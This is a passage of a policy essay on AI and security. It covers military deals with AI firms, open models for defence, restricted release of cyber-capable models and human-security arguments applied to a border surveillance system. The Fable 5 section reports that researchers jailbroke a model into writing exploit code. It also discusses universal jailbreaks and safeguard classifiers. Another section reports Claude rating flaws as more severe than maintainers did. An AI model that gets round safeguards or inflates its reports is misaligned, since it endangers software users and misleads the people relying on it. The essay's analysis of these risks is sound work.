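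Google dropped that pledge in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced its new principles, didn't mention the pledge. In it, Google described a global competition for AI leadership, said that democracies should lead, and promised to assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweigh the risks. But the post didn't explain why democracies needed Google's help with weapons, which the company would have had to do to justify the change. Someone can believe that democracies should lead and also that Google should leave weapons to other firms, as it had for years.

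Google's 2026 report on responsible AI says that the new principles still guide its work. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, a day after about 600 employees urged it to refuse such work. A spokesperson said Google still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the agreement gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google may also never learn whether someone on a classified network has used Gemini to help design a weapon that it could decline to build itself, such as a drone swarm.

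### Open models for defence

Meta's version of the argument favours open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In November 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that Meta was making its Llama models available to US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. Oracle was using Llama to put together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' weaknesses.

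*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced in September 2025 that this access would extend to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already had it. Kaplan explained that a government can run an open model on its own secure computers, train it further on secret data and install it on devices in the field, all without sending anything to an AI company.

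Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a conversation that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source," according to TechSpot's report on the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements. Nvidia's agreement covers its open Nemotron models, which suit agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The military can inspect how these models are built and alter them for its own purposes.

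Kaplan's point about control is stronger than Huang's about inspection. An army that holds its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will disable or change it during an operation, which is the concern behind Trump's rule in NSPM-11. Inspection reveals less than the word suggests, because an engineer can't tell from the billions of numbers in the file what the model will do when an officer gives it a misleading report. But she can test the model as often as she likes without the developer's permission, and be sure that the version she tested is the one in use. Both would help her write a safety case.

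Enemies can also download the file, look for inputs that make the model fail, and try them on the army's version. The army can keep its further training secret, but its version may share weaknesses with the public one. Huang's claim therefore needs evidence that the army's engineers will find and fix these weaknesses before an enemy exploits them.

Open models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that democracies should hold a lead, since anyone can use them, including the states that are supposed to stay behind. Clegg answered that the world would probably settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not", and that an American standard would then be better than a Chinese one. He took a lead to mean that other countries build on American models, even if those countries can do everything that Americans can. Meyer (2024) doubted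 that Meta would easily persuade the US government that a truly open standard served national security.

Amodei rejects a similar argument that some people make for selling chips to China, which is that America wins if the world uses its technology. He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He was writing about hardware, but his objection would also apply to open models if they became as powerful as he expects. Clegg's argument is stronger for a model that summarises maintenance manuals, because an enemy gains little from having it.

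Meta was not part of the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026, but Reflection was, even though it had not yet released its first open model. The military may still use Llama, because a contractor or a cloud company can supply an open model without Meta's involvement.

### When the seller makes the argument

Companies that say democracies need powerful AI are usually also selling it. In its security paper for *OpenAI for Countries*, its programme for working with foreign governments, OpenAI lists an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its aims. The phrase equates a political ideal with a national product, though a French citizen might think a French model under French law was at least as democratic. In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI in a newspaper article that also called for investment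 in infrastructure. GZERO Media (2024) detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic. According to The Decoder, some accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Officials have interests too, such as larger budgets, but they don't usually profit from a sale. Clingendael's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2026) adds that technology executives now have direct influence within the US government. A company can therefore help persuade officials that a threat exists and then sell them a product to counter it.

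This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to what a company says against its own interest. Amodei's support for keeping chips from China hardly goes against Anthropic's interest, because Nvidia would lose the sales and the restriction would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His statement that AI companies are themselves a danger and need close scrutiny goes against that interest more.

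The other difference is that a government already has the authority to decide how to use a system, whereas a company has to claim a say. This is awkward for developers who argue that democratic governments deserve the most powerful technology because those governments are accountable, but then refuse to let them use it in ways the law allows. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate among Harvard students in which some participants objected that makers of artillery and rifles get no veto over how their weapons are used.

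The developers can answer that a government may be accountable in general and still lack good rules for a new technology. Amodei's example of recorded conversations shows such a gap in the rules, and a company that sees one has a reason not to supply a tool that would exploit it. But this justifies holding back only until legislators act. Rosen (2026) argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts cannot replace rules made by public institutions, and the companies largely agree. Amodei supports new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its role is to inform such decisions, not to make them alone, and it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

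## The case for giving defenders powerful systems first

A developer with a lead can use it to decide who gets a new model first. Anthropic and OpenAI have built models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software, and both have given selected users fuller access to them than the public gets. Anthropic reasons that attackers will soon have models just as good, so the people who maintain software should use the time until then to repair it.

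Repairing a software flaw takes longer than exploiting it, and giving defenders a powerful model first makes up for the delay. If a hospital's software has a flaw, the same model can help the vendor repair it or help a criminal break in through it. If both get the model on the same day, the criminal can attack as soon as he finds the flaw, while the vendor must write and test a patch and the hospital must install it. Keeping the model from everyone doesn't solve the problem, because the flaw remains and another developer may soon release an equally capable model.

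Like Hegseth, supporters of this approach think delay is dangerous, but they want fast deployment only for people making repairs and ask everyone else to wait. They also aim to protect more than a single state, since the same operating systems run hospitals and banks in many countries.

### What a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every h months, and that attackers get an equally good model L months after the defenders do. The share of flaws that defenders repair in time is then

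**1 − 2^(−L/h)**

In a hypothetical example, attackers lag defenders by four months. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, they will have repaired 75 per cent by the time the attackers catch up. If repairing half takes them six months, they will have repaired only about 37 per cent, and would need a one-year lead to reach 75 per cent.

Only the ratio of L to h matters, so repairing flaws twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead. This is useful because a developer can't do much to slow its rivals but can pay for repairs.

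The formula overstates the defenders' advantage in two ways. It counts all flaws equally, although an attacker may need only one, and 25 per cent of a large number of flaws still leaves many ways in. It also treats a flaw as repaired once a patch exists, although users may take months to install it.

### Who got Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first large programme of this kind on 7 April. Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, publicly. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they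 would pay for use, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet its security requirements, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so Glasswing reached only a tiny fraction of them.

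On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the next model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block obviously harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities. They also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers blocked requests instead.

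A programmer at a small firm who asks Fable 5 to check her own code may therefore get a refusal when a Glasswing partner would get an answer. Anthropic has tried to reduce this unfairness by letting security professionals apply for fewer restrictions, and on 6 October it expanded that scheme to three levels of access.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A small group of testers can find out what Astra can do but can't repair much of the world's software, so any large benefit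 to defenders will depend on how quickly Daybreak grows.

### How capable the models are

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on two cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. One of them has 32 steps. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges.

Long simulations are hard because errors accumulate. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and couldn't retry, it would finish about 3 per cent of the time. With a 98 per cent chance at each step, it would finish about half the time. A model that completes the range must therefore be very reliable at each step or good at recovering from its mistakes. Completing the range doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended company, whose staff would be looking for intruders.

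Mythos Preview also found real flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model on version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The browser versions differed, and perhaps the effort did too, but those differences are unlikely to account for all of a tenfold increase.

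In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects to Anthropic withholding the details. If attackers already have a model as good as the defenders', L is zero and so is the share of flaws repaired in time. Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The ranges support the claim about exploitation better than a count of flaws would, because they test a whole attack. Restricting Mythos Preview is therefore easier to justify as a way to withhold help with attacks than as a way to keep attackers from finding flaws.

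### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

By late May, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

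Anthropic's public dashboard gives a rough estimate of h, the time it takes to halve the number of unpatched flaws, for open-source software. By 22 May, according to a copy posted by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 532 patches added in those five months or so fixed flaws that were already open in May, they would cover only about 35 per cent of the 1,499 open then, which implies an h of about eight and a half months. At that pace, defenders would repair about 39 per cent of flaws in time with a six-month lead, and about 62 per cent with a twelve-month lead.

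These figures may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch. Companies also work faster when they fix their own code. In three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. But the figures leave out flaws Anthropic has found but not yet reported, which nobody else can fix unless they find them too. Patrick Garrity of the security vendor VulnCheck examined the records when the project was almost five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which Anthropic's ledger listed 2,736 and marked 202 as fixed. The dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, and he couldn't reconcile that number with the ledger's.

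Garrity also found that Claude exaggerated the danger. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Inflated ratings can delay urgent repairs by drawing volunteers to less serious flaws. Garrity still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

Anthropic accepts that verifying and patching flaws is now the bottleneck, and says it will shift its support towards that work. Its original spending was better suited to finding flaws. It set aside up to 25 times as much for credits to use the model as it gave to open-source security organisations, although partners can also use the model to write patches.

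### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order affects who gets powerful models and how quickly people make repairs.

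For access, Trump told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
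- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose those partners together with the government.

The order puts the government ahead of the other defenders. The others lose no time if the developer would have spent those 30 days on its own tests anyway, but their head start is shorter if they have to wait. In the example with a four-month lead, a one-month wait reduces the share repaired in time from 75 to about 65 per cent when h is two months, and from 37 to about 29 per cent when h is six. The government's early access has to prevent enough harm to make up for this reduction.

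Trump ordered a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check them and help distribute patches. He also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures directly address the bottleneck in repairs. For example, a clearinghouse could stop five companies from each reporting the same flaw to the same volunteer.

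The section on access states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. But it doesn't stop officials from using other powers to restrict a model, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

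The government's letter, from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, cited technologies essential to US national security. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't explain the specific concern. The company understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

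Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, a criminal who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model, and the directive would have prevented harm only if Fable 5 offered something the others didn't.

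A better argument for the government's caution is that Anthropic had released a model with Mythos-level abilities to the public behind safeguards, while saying that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Such a jailbreak would end the defenders' head start. An official who learned that one bypass had worked might reasonably have wanted to know whether a worse one was close. But officials could have checked this quickly by asking whether the reported method unlocked anything that public models couldn't do.

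Most of the technical details come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. It says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

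The suspension also hurt the people the restricted release was meant to help. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, although the directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models. Some US organisations regained access on 26 June, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for other domestic and foreign partners.

Fortune (2026) describes Lutnick as wanting to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In his post, he wrote of alignment "across the US Government", which sounds more like agreement among agencies (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). He also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary system. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that his department reserved the right to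 bring licensing back if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include working with officials on security for future models.

### Who should decide

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that restricted access gives defenders an advantage only if they also get information in time to patch. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to work with CAISI to collect information about AI risks and pass it to federal agencies and industry. They also propose using AI to test federal networks and repair critical infrastructure, accrediting independent testers, and establishing CAISI in law with at least $84 million a year.

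They would also protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They consider most leading companies vulnerable to skilled criminals and foreign states. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos would reduce L to zero regardless of Anthropic's terms of access, so protecting the weights may matter as much as the choice of partners.

During the suspension, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a different diagnosis in Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Hurel accepts that the models matter to national security and that some users should get more access than others. She objects to a few officials and companies deciding who gets access on terms that outsiders can't see, and points out that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one. She contrasts the American order with the European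 Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models, but under published legal powers.

Hurel calls this securitization, and the term fits this case better than it fits an army buying software under ordinary rules. Lutnick used exceptional powers on national security grounds and didn't publicly explain the threat. Like Hegseth's waivers, his action didn't need legislative approval.

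She expects secrecy to weaken security in two ways. Foreign users who can lose access to a model overnight will turn to their own models or open Chinese ones, so American companies and officials will have less influence over how they use AI. And companies that negotiate with Washington one at a time will find it hard to refuse its requests, especially when the government has just labelled one of them a supply-chain risk. The first effect may be slow, since a bank that needs the best model can't easily replace it, but the suspension gave foreign customers a good reason to start looking for alternatives.

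Rosen and Covino's proposals meet only part of this criticism. A law for CAISI and accredited outside testers would make decisions easier to examine. Rosen and Covino also suggest closer work with Britain's AI Security Institute. But their information hub would mainly serve American agencies and companies, and would do little for a hospital supplier in Lyon that had been refused access to Mythos. The executive order also creates no right that such a supplier could enforce.

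Others have answered parts of the criticism without addressing Hurel directly. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, calls the June episode a "pickup game" because the government and industry invented the rules as they went along. She agrees with Hurel about the disorder but wants a permanent centre where officials and companies share classified information, with limits on using it to punish companies. She argues that developers need intelligence about real attackers to design good safeguards but can't share it widely among staff who include foreign citizens.

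The developers also want clearer rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners in June, the company said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but a published process would also bind them. Anthropic, for example, would find it harder to choose its own partners on criteria it describes only in outline.

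Hersman's argument justifies secrecy about intelligence and perhaps about the tests, since an attacker could learn from them, but it doesn't justify secrecy about the procedure. The NSA could keep its cyber tests classified while the government published what triggers a review, how long it may last, what a trusted partner must do to qualify and how a rejected applicant can appeal. Hurel acknowledges that formal standards take a long time to write, and suggests that governments and companies first agree on minimum rules for disclosure.

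## Human security and societal security

When American officials decided in June 2026 which organisations could use Mythos 5, nothing obliged them to consider patients in foreign hospitals, who depend on software that the model could help repair. An argument from human security would count these patients, because human security concerns the protection of individuals, whatever their nationality. Societal security concerns the identity of a group, usually a nation or an ethnic minority. People confuse the two because both differ from national security, but a government can protect a nation's identity by treating individuals harshly.

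### From secure borders to secure people

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) brought human security into international politics in 1994. Gasper (2020) credits the economist Mahbub ul Haq, who had launched UNDP's Human Development Report office and wanted to humanise discussions of security too. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994), most people's insecurity comes more from worries about daily life, such as food, work and crime, than from dread of a cataclysm. UNDP defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden, hurtful disruptions of daily life. It grouped the threats under seven types of security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political.

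UNDP's account of the Bengal famine of 1943 shows that a focus on individuals can reveal a threat that isn't visible in the total food supply. Between two and three million people died, although Bengal had 9 per cent more grain per person than in 1941. A wartime boom had pushed up prices, and rural labourers could no longer afford to eat.

UNDP also argued that preventing a crisis costs less than responding to one. It estimated that HIV and AIDS cost about $240 billion during the 1980s, and thought that even a few billion spent on primary health care and family planning education could have helped contain the disease. UNDP made this judgment in hindsight, but it explains why advocates of human security tend to call for action before anyone can prove there is an emergency.

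*Human Security Now* (2003), the report of the Commission on Human Security led by Sadako Ogata and Amartya Sen, gave the idea a more demanding form. The commission wanted to protect "the vital core of all human lives" from critical (severe) and pervasive (widespread) threats. It chose not to list what belongs to the vital core, because people and societies differ about what is essential. It also wanted to empower people to act on their own behalf, so a system that protects people but gives them no say meets only half of its standard. The commission regarded the state as the main provider of security, but recognized that states often fail their people and sometimes threaten them.

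Governments accepted a more cautious version. The UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (resolution 66/290, 2012) states that all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and want. But it gives governments the primary role, creates no new legal obligations and states that human security does not replace state security. It also rules out the threat or use of force in the name of human security. UN News (2012) reports that members adopted it by consensus, after Jordan's representative explained that it was distinct from the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. The resolution therefore provides neither a justification for AI weapons nor a legal basis for people harmed by them to sue.

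Ten years later, UNDP added digital technology to the threats to human security. Its *New threats to human security in the anthropocene* (2022) reports that people's sense of safety was low in almost every country, and that some of the healthiest, richest and best-educated people were more anxious than a decade earlier. These findings are evidence of what Wolfers called subjective security and don't establish that people's lives had become more dangerous. UNDP proposes combining protection and empowerment with solidarity, according to Global Issues' *In an anxious world, time to redefine progress* (2022). Solidarity matters for AI because a system may benefit people in one country and harm people in another.

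### Who speaks for a society?

Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, two of the scholars behind securitization theory, had earlier helped develop the idea of societal security in a 1993 book on migration and identity in Europe. *Societal security and social psychology* (Theiler, 2003) quotes Wæver's definition, under which a society is secure if it can sustain its traditional language, culture, association, customs, and religious and national identity "within acceptable conditions for evolution". The last phrase allows for change, such as a language absorbing foreign words.

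A state's survival depends on keeping its sovereignty, and a society's on whether its members can still live as "us". These aims can conflict. A government that assimilates a minority may make the state more secure and the minority less so, while a minority that secedes to secure its identity may make the state less secure. Wæver and his colleagues thought that fears of losing a shared identity had contributed to the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union.

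Societal security can also conflict with human security. McSweeney (1996), in *Identity and security*, points out that the 1993 book expressly declined to follow theorists who had shifted their focus from the state to the individual. Community security is the closest of UNDP's seven categories to societal security, but UNDP valued groups for the support they give their members. It also observed that traditional communities may keep bonded labourers or practise female genital mutilation, so a custom that is part of a society's security could threaten the security of a girl who belongs to it.

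McSweeney's main criticism concerns who may say that a society is in danger. The 1993 book conceded that anyone can claim to speak for society, but said that only hindsight shows whose claim had support. McSweeney found this unhelpful. He argued that evidence can correct a mistaken fear of invasion, but that there is no comparable way to correct a claim about who "we" are. He also thought that conflict may lead people to have separate identities, whereas the book treated identity as the cause of conflict.

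Theiler defends Wæver and his colleagues by arguing that they never claimed nations are natural objects, and that an identity people have constructed can still be stable enough to analyse over a few years. But he agrees that they were wrong to treat societies as agents with preferences of their own. An official deciding whether to deploy a system will have the same problem, because he can't consult a society, only voters, parties and minority organisations, who will disagree with one another.

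### AI surveillance at a border

Suppose a border agency wants to connect its cameras, drones and travel records to a general-purpose model. The model would alert patrols to people crossing between official posts and select travellers at the posts for questioning. The agency says this will help it catch smugglers.

A state-centred assessment would measure how many crossings the system detects, how quickly patrols respond and how well the software resists attack. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the posts in a month and ten are smugglers. The system flags nine of the ten, along with 1 per cent of everyone else. The agency can truthfully report that it catches 90 per cent of smugglers and clears 99 per cent of innocent travellers, but about 1,000 of the 1,009 people flagged have done nothing wrong. The agency will count the hours its officers spend questioning them, but it has less reason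 to count what the travellers lose.

UNDP's seven categories make it harder to overlook those losses.

| Part of human security | What it covers | What the border system might do |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | An assured basic income | A worker who crosses daily misses shifts after repeated false alarms and loses her job |
| Food | Physical and economic access to food | Herders avoid a watched crossing and can't reach pasture |
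| Health | Protection from disease, and access to care | People take longer, hotter routes, or avoid clinics that they think share data |
| Environmental | A healthy physical environment | New towers and patrol roads damage land that people live on |
| Personal | Safety from physical violence | Patrols find a stranded family in time, or migrants turn to violent smugglers to avoid the cameras |
| Community | The identity and support that people get from a group | Officers stop one ethnic group far more often than others |
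| Political | Basic human rights and freedom from repression | Officers send a dissident back to the government she fled |

These harms are possible, not certain, and some would probably be minor. For example, one surveillance system is unlikely to do much environmental damage. But the herders' problem could be much worse than it looks to an agency that sees only an irregular crossing. During a drought in the 1970s, Tuareg nomads in the Sahara found it much harder to move their herds to distant water, and according to UNDP as many as 125,000 people starved.

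The agency may count some of the harms as successes. The Commission on Human Security cited a study which found that 90 per cent of foreign migrant sex workers in the Balkans were victims of trafficking, but only 30 per cent were recognised as victims and 7 per cent received help. Governments prosecuted such women for entering illegally. If the new system detects a trafficked woman and officers charge her, the agency's figures improve. They also improve if migrants no longer appear on the cameras because they have taken a more dangerous desert route. The agency would learn of deaths on that route only if it thought them worth counting, and some might occur in another country.

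A state-centred assessment leaves these people out mainly because most of them are foreigners. A conscientious agency might well consider the commuter's job if she were a citizen and could complain to her representative. Resolution 66/290 only partly solves this problem, because it entitles every individual to freedom from fear but makes governments responsible for "their citizens". A refugee's own government may be persecuting her. The 1951 Refugee Convention gives her firmer protection, because it prohibits states from returning refugees to places where their lives may be in danger.

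Human security can sometimes support border control. In 1994 UNDP listed "excessive international migration" among six emerging threats, and the commission recognised that armed groups hiding among refugees can spread a war into a neighbouring country. Human security also covers people who live near the border. Their safety may justify watching for armed groups, but it does little to justify using the same system to find farm workers.

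Societal security provides another argument for the cameras, one that is harder to control. If a politician persuades voters that migration threatens the nation's identity, detecting more migrants becomes an end in itself, whether or not any of them is dangerous. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* argues that treating that border as a matter of societal and national security legitimised emergency measures, including separating young children from their parents. A minority that lives on both sides of a border could also use the concept to oppose the cameras, since its language and customs may depend on visits that the cameras discourage, and the concept provides no basis for deciding which group's identity should prevail.

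### Human security in writing on AI

Few documents on military AI that share these concerns base their arguments on human security. UNDP's 2022 report applies the concept to digital technology in general and has a chapter on the threats such technology poses. By contrast, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) addresses "international peace and security", the traditional language of relations between states. It summarises submissions from governments. Humanitarian and human-rights bodies also contributed, including the International Committee of the Red Cross and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

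UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* explains that AI software that recommends targets for strikes lets commanders process more data faster, but raises concerns about human oversight and proportionality, especially if officers defer too readily to the software. Proportionality, a rule of the law of war, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A strike can satisfy this rule and still reduce human security by killing a family, so legal and human-security arguments are not equivalent.

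Campaigners' view of what counts as harm is closer to that of the older UNDP reports. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom listed bias, privacy, environmental damage and "digital dehumanisation" in its submission to the Secretary-General (WILPF (2025)). Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, warns in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that competition between states makes armies more likely to use AI in complex settings it isn't suited to, at significant risk to civilians. Khlaaf and West also warn of civilian deaths, but they argue mainly from US national security. This may persuade defence officials more easily, but it gives them no reason to worry about failures that harm only foreigners.

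UN members have so far agreed to little beyond further talks. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States and Russia among those against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a forum on military AI and consultations on how companies should behave. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* reports that the resulting guidelines will cover human rights but be voluntary.

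Other researchers want to make societies more resilient to advanced AI, whoever uses it. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued for this in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) because they expected restrictions on a model to become less effective as similar abilities became cheaper and more widespread. Societies would therefore also have to reduce the harm those abilities cause. The paper distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. If criminals clone voices to rob pensioners, for example, the police can deter some of them, banks can delay suspicious transfers, and insurers can repay victims.

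Giving defenders time to repair software serves the same aim. The referent is again a society, but the value at stake is its essential functions, such as payments, hospitals and elections, more than its identity. This makes resilience easier to measure than Wæver's societal security, because an engineer can check whether a hospital still works during a cyberattack. But resilience can hide individual losses. A banking system may recover from a wave of fraud within a day while some pensioners never get their savings back. A developer could also use resilience as an excuse to release a dangerous model and leave everyone else to adapt.

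### When people's security favours deployment

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opposes weapons that kill without human control, but he supports many other uses of AI in and around conflicts. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that these include predicting food shortages and displacement after disasters, finding landmines, and using uncrewed vehicles to evacuate the wounded from places that medical teams can't reach. Delay can lead to deaths in these cases, as in Hegseth's. For example, a better cyclone warning system can't help people hit by a storm before it is deployed. Cyclones killed about 800,000 people between 1967 and 1991, according to Red Cross and Red Crescent figures cited by UNDP.

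The argument for deploying AI quickly is equally good in health care. In the early 1990s, industrial countries had about one doctor for every 400 people, while sub-Saharan Africa had one for every 36,000. Where doctors are still that scarce, a nurse may have to choose between an imperfect model's advice and no advice at all. The case for using the same model would be much weaker in a rich city's hospital, where the nurse could ask a specialist instead.

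Anyone who justifies such a system by its benefit to people still has to check whether the benefit will reach them. A model that predicted hunger from harvests alone would have missed the Bengal famine, because the problem was prices and wages. Even a correct warning might not have helped, since the colonial government kept denying the famine when 100,000 sick and destitute people were on the streets of Calcutta. Before deploying a famine warning system, an aid agency should therefore test it on past shortages with different causes and settle who will release food when it gives a warning.

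The first questions about a cyclone warning are whether people will get it in a language they understand and whether they have somewhere safe to go. False alarms also matter, because a fisherman who loses three days' income to one may ignore the next warning. The commission's emphasis on empowerment suggests asking fishermen beforehand how many false alarms they would accept, although they can't decide how much risk everyone else should bear. In a clinic, the nurse should be able to overrule the model, and somebody should check its accuracy on her own patients. An engineer could write all of these conditions into a safety case.

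The border system might also be easier to justify as a rescue service. The cameras and model could stay much the same, but alerts would go to medical teams, and the agency would withhold the data from deportation officials. If the agency won't accept that separation, its claim that the system saves lives is a poor reason to approve it.

### Is the idea too broad to guide a decision?

In 2001 the political scientist Roland Paris argued in *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* that human security was too broad and vague to guide policy. Its definitions ranged from physical safety to psychological well-being and gave officials little help in choosing between competing goals. He suspected the vagueness was partly deliberate, because it held together a coalition of governments, development agencies and campaigners who wanted different things. He still thought the phrase could be a useful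 label for a field of research.

The border example largely supports his view. The seven categories are a good checklist, but the agency can't use them to decide whether rescuing ten families outweighs a hundred commuters losing their jobs. Almost any policy affects at least one category, so both sides of the dispute can say they are defending human security.

National security has the same defect, as Wolfers complained, so officials who appeal to either idea need to say what they are protecting and what they would give up to protect it.

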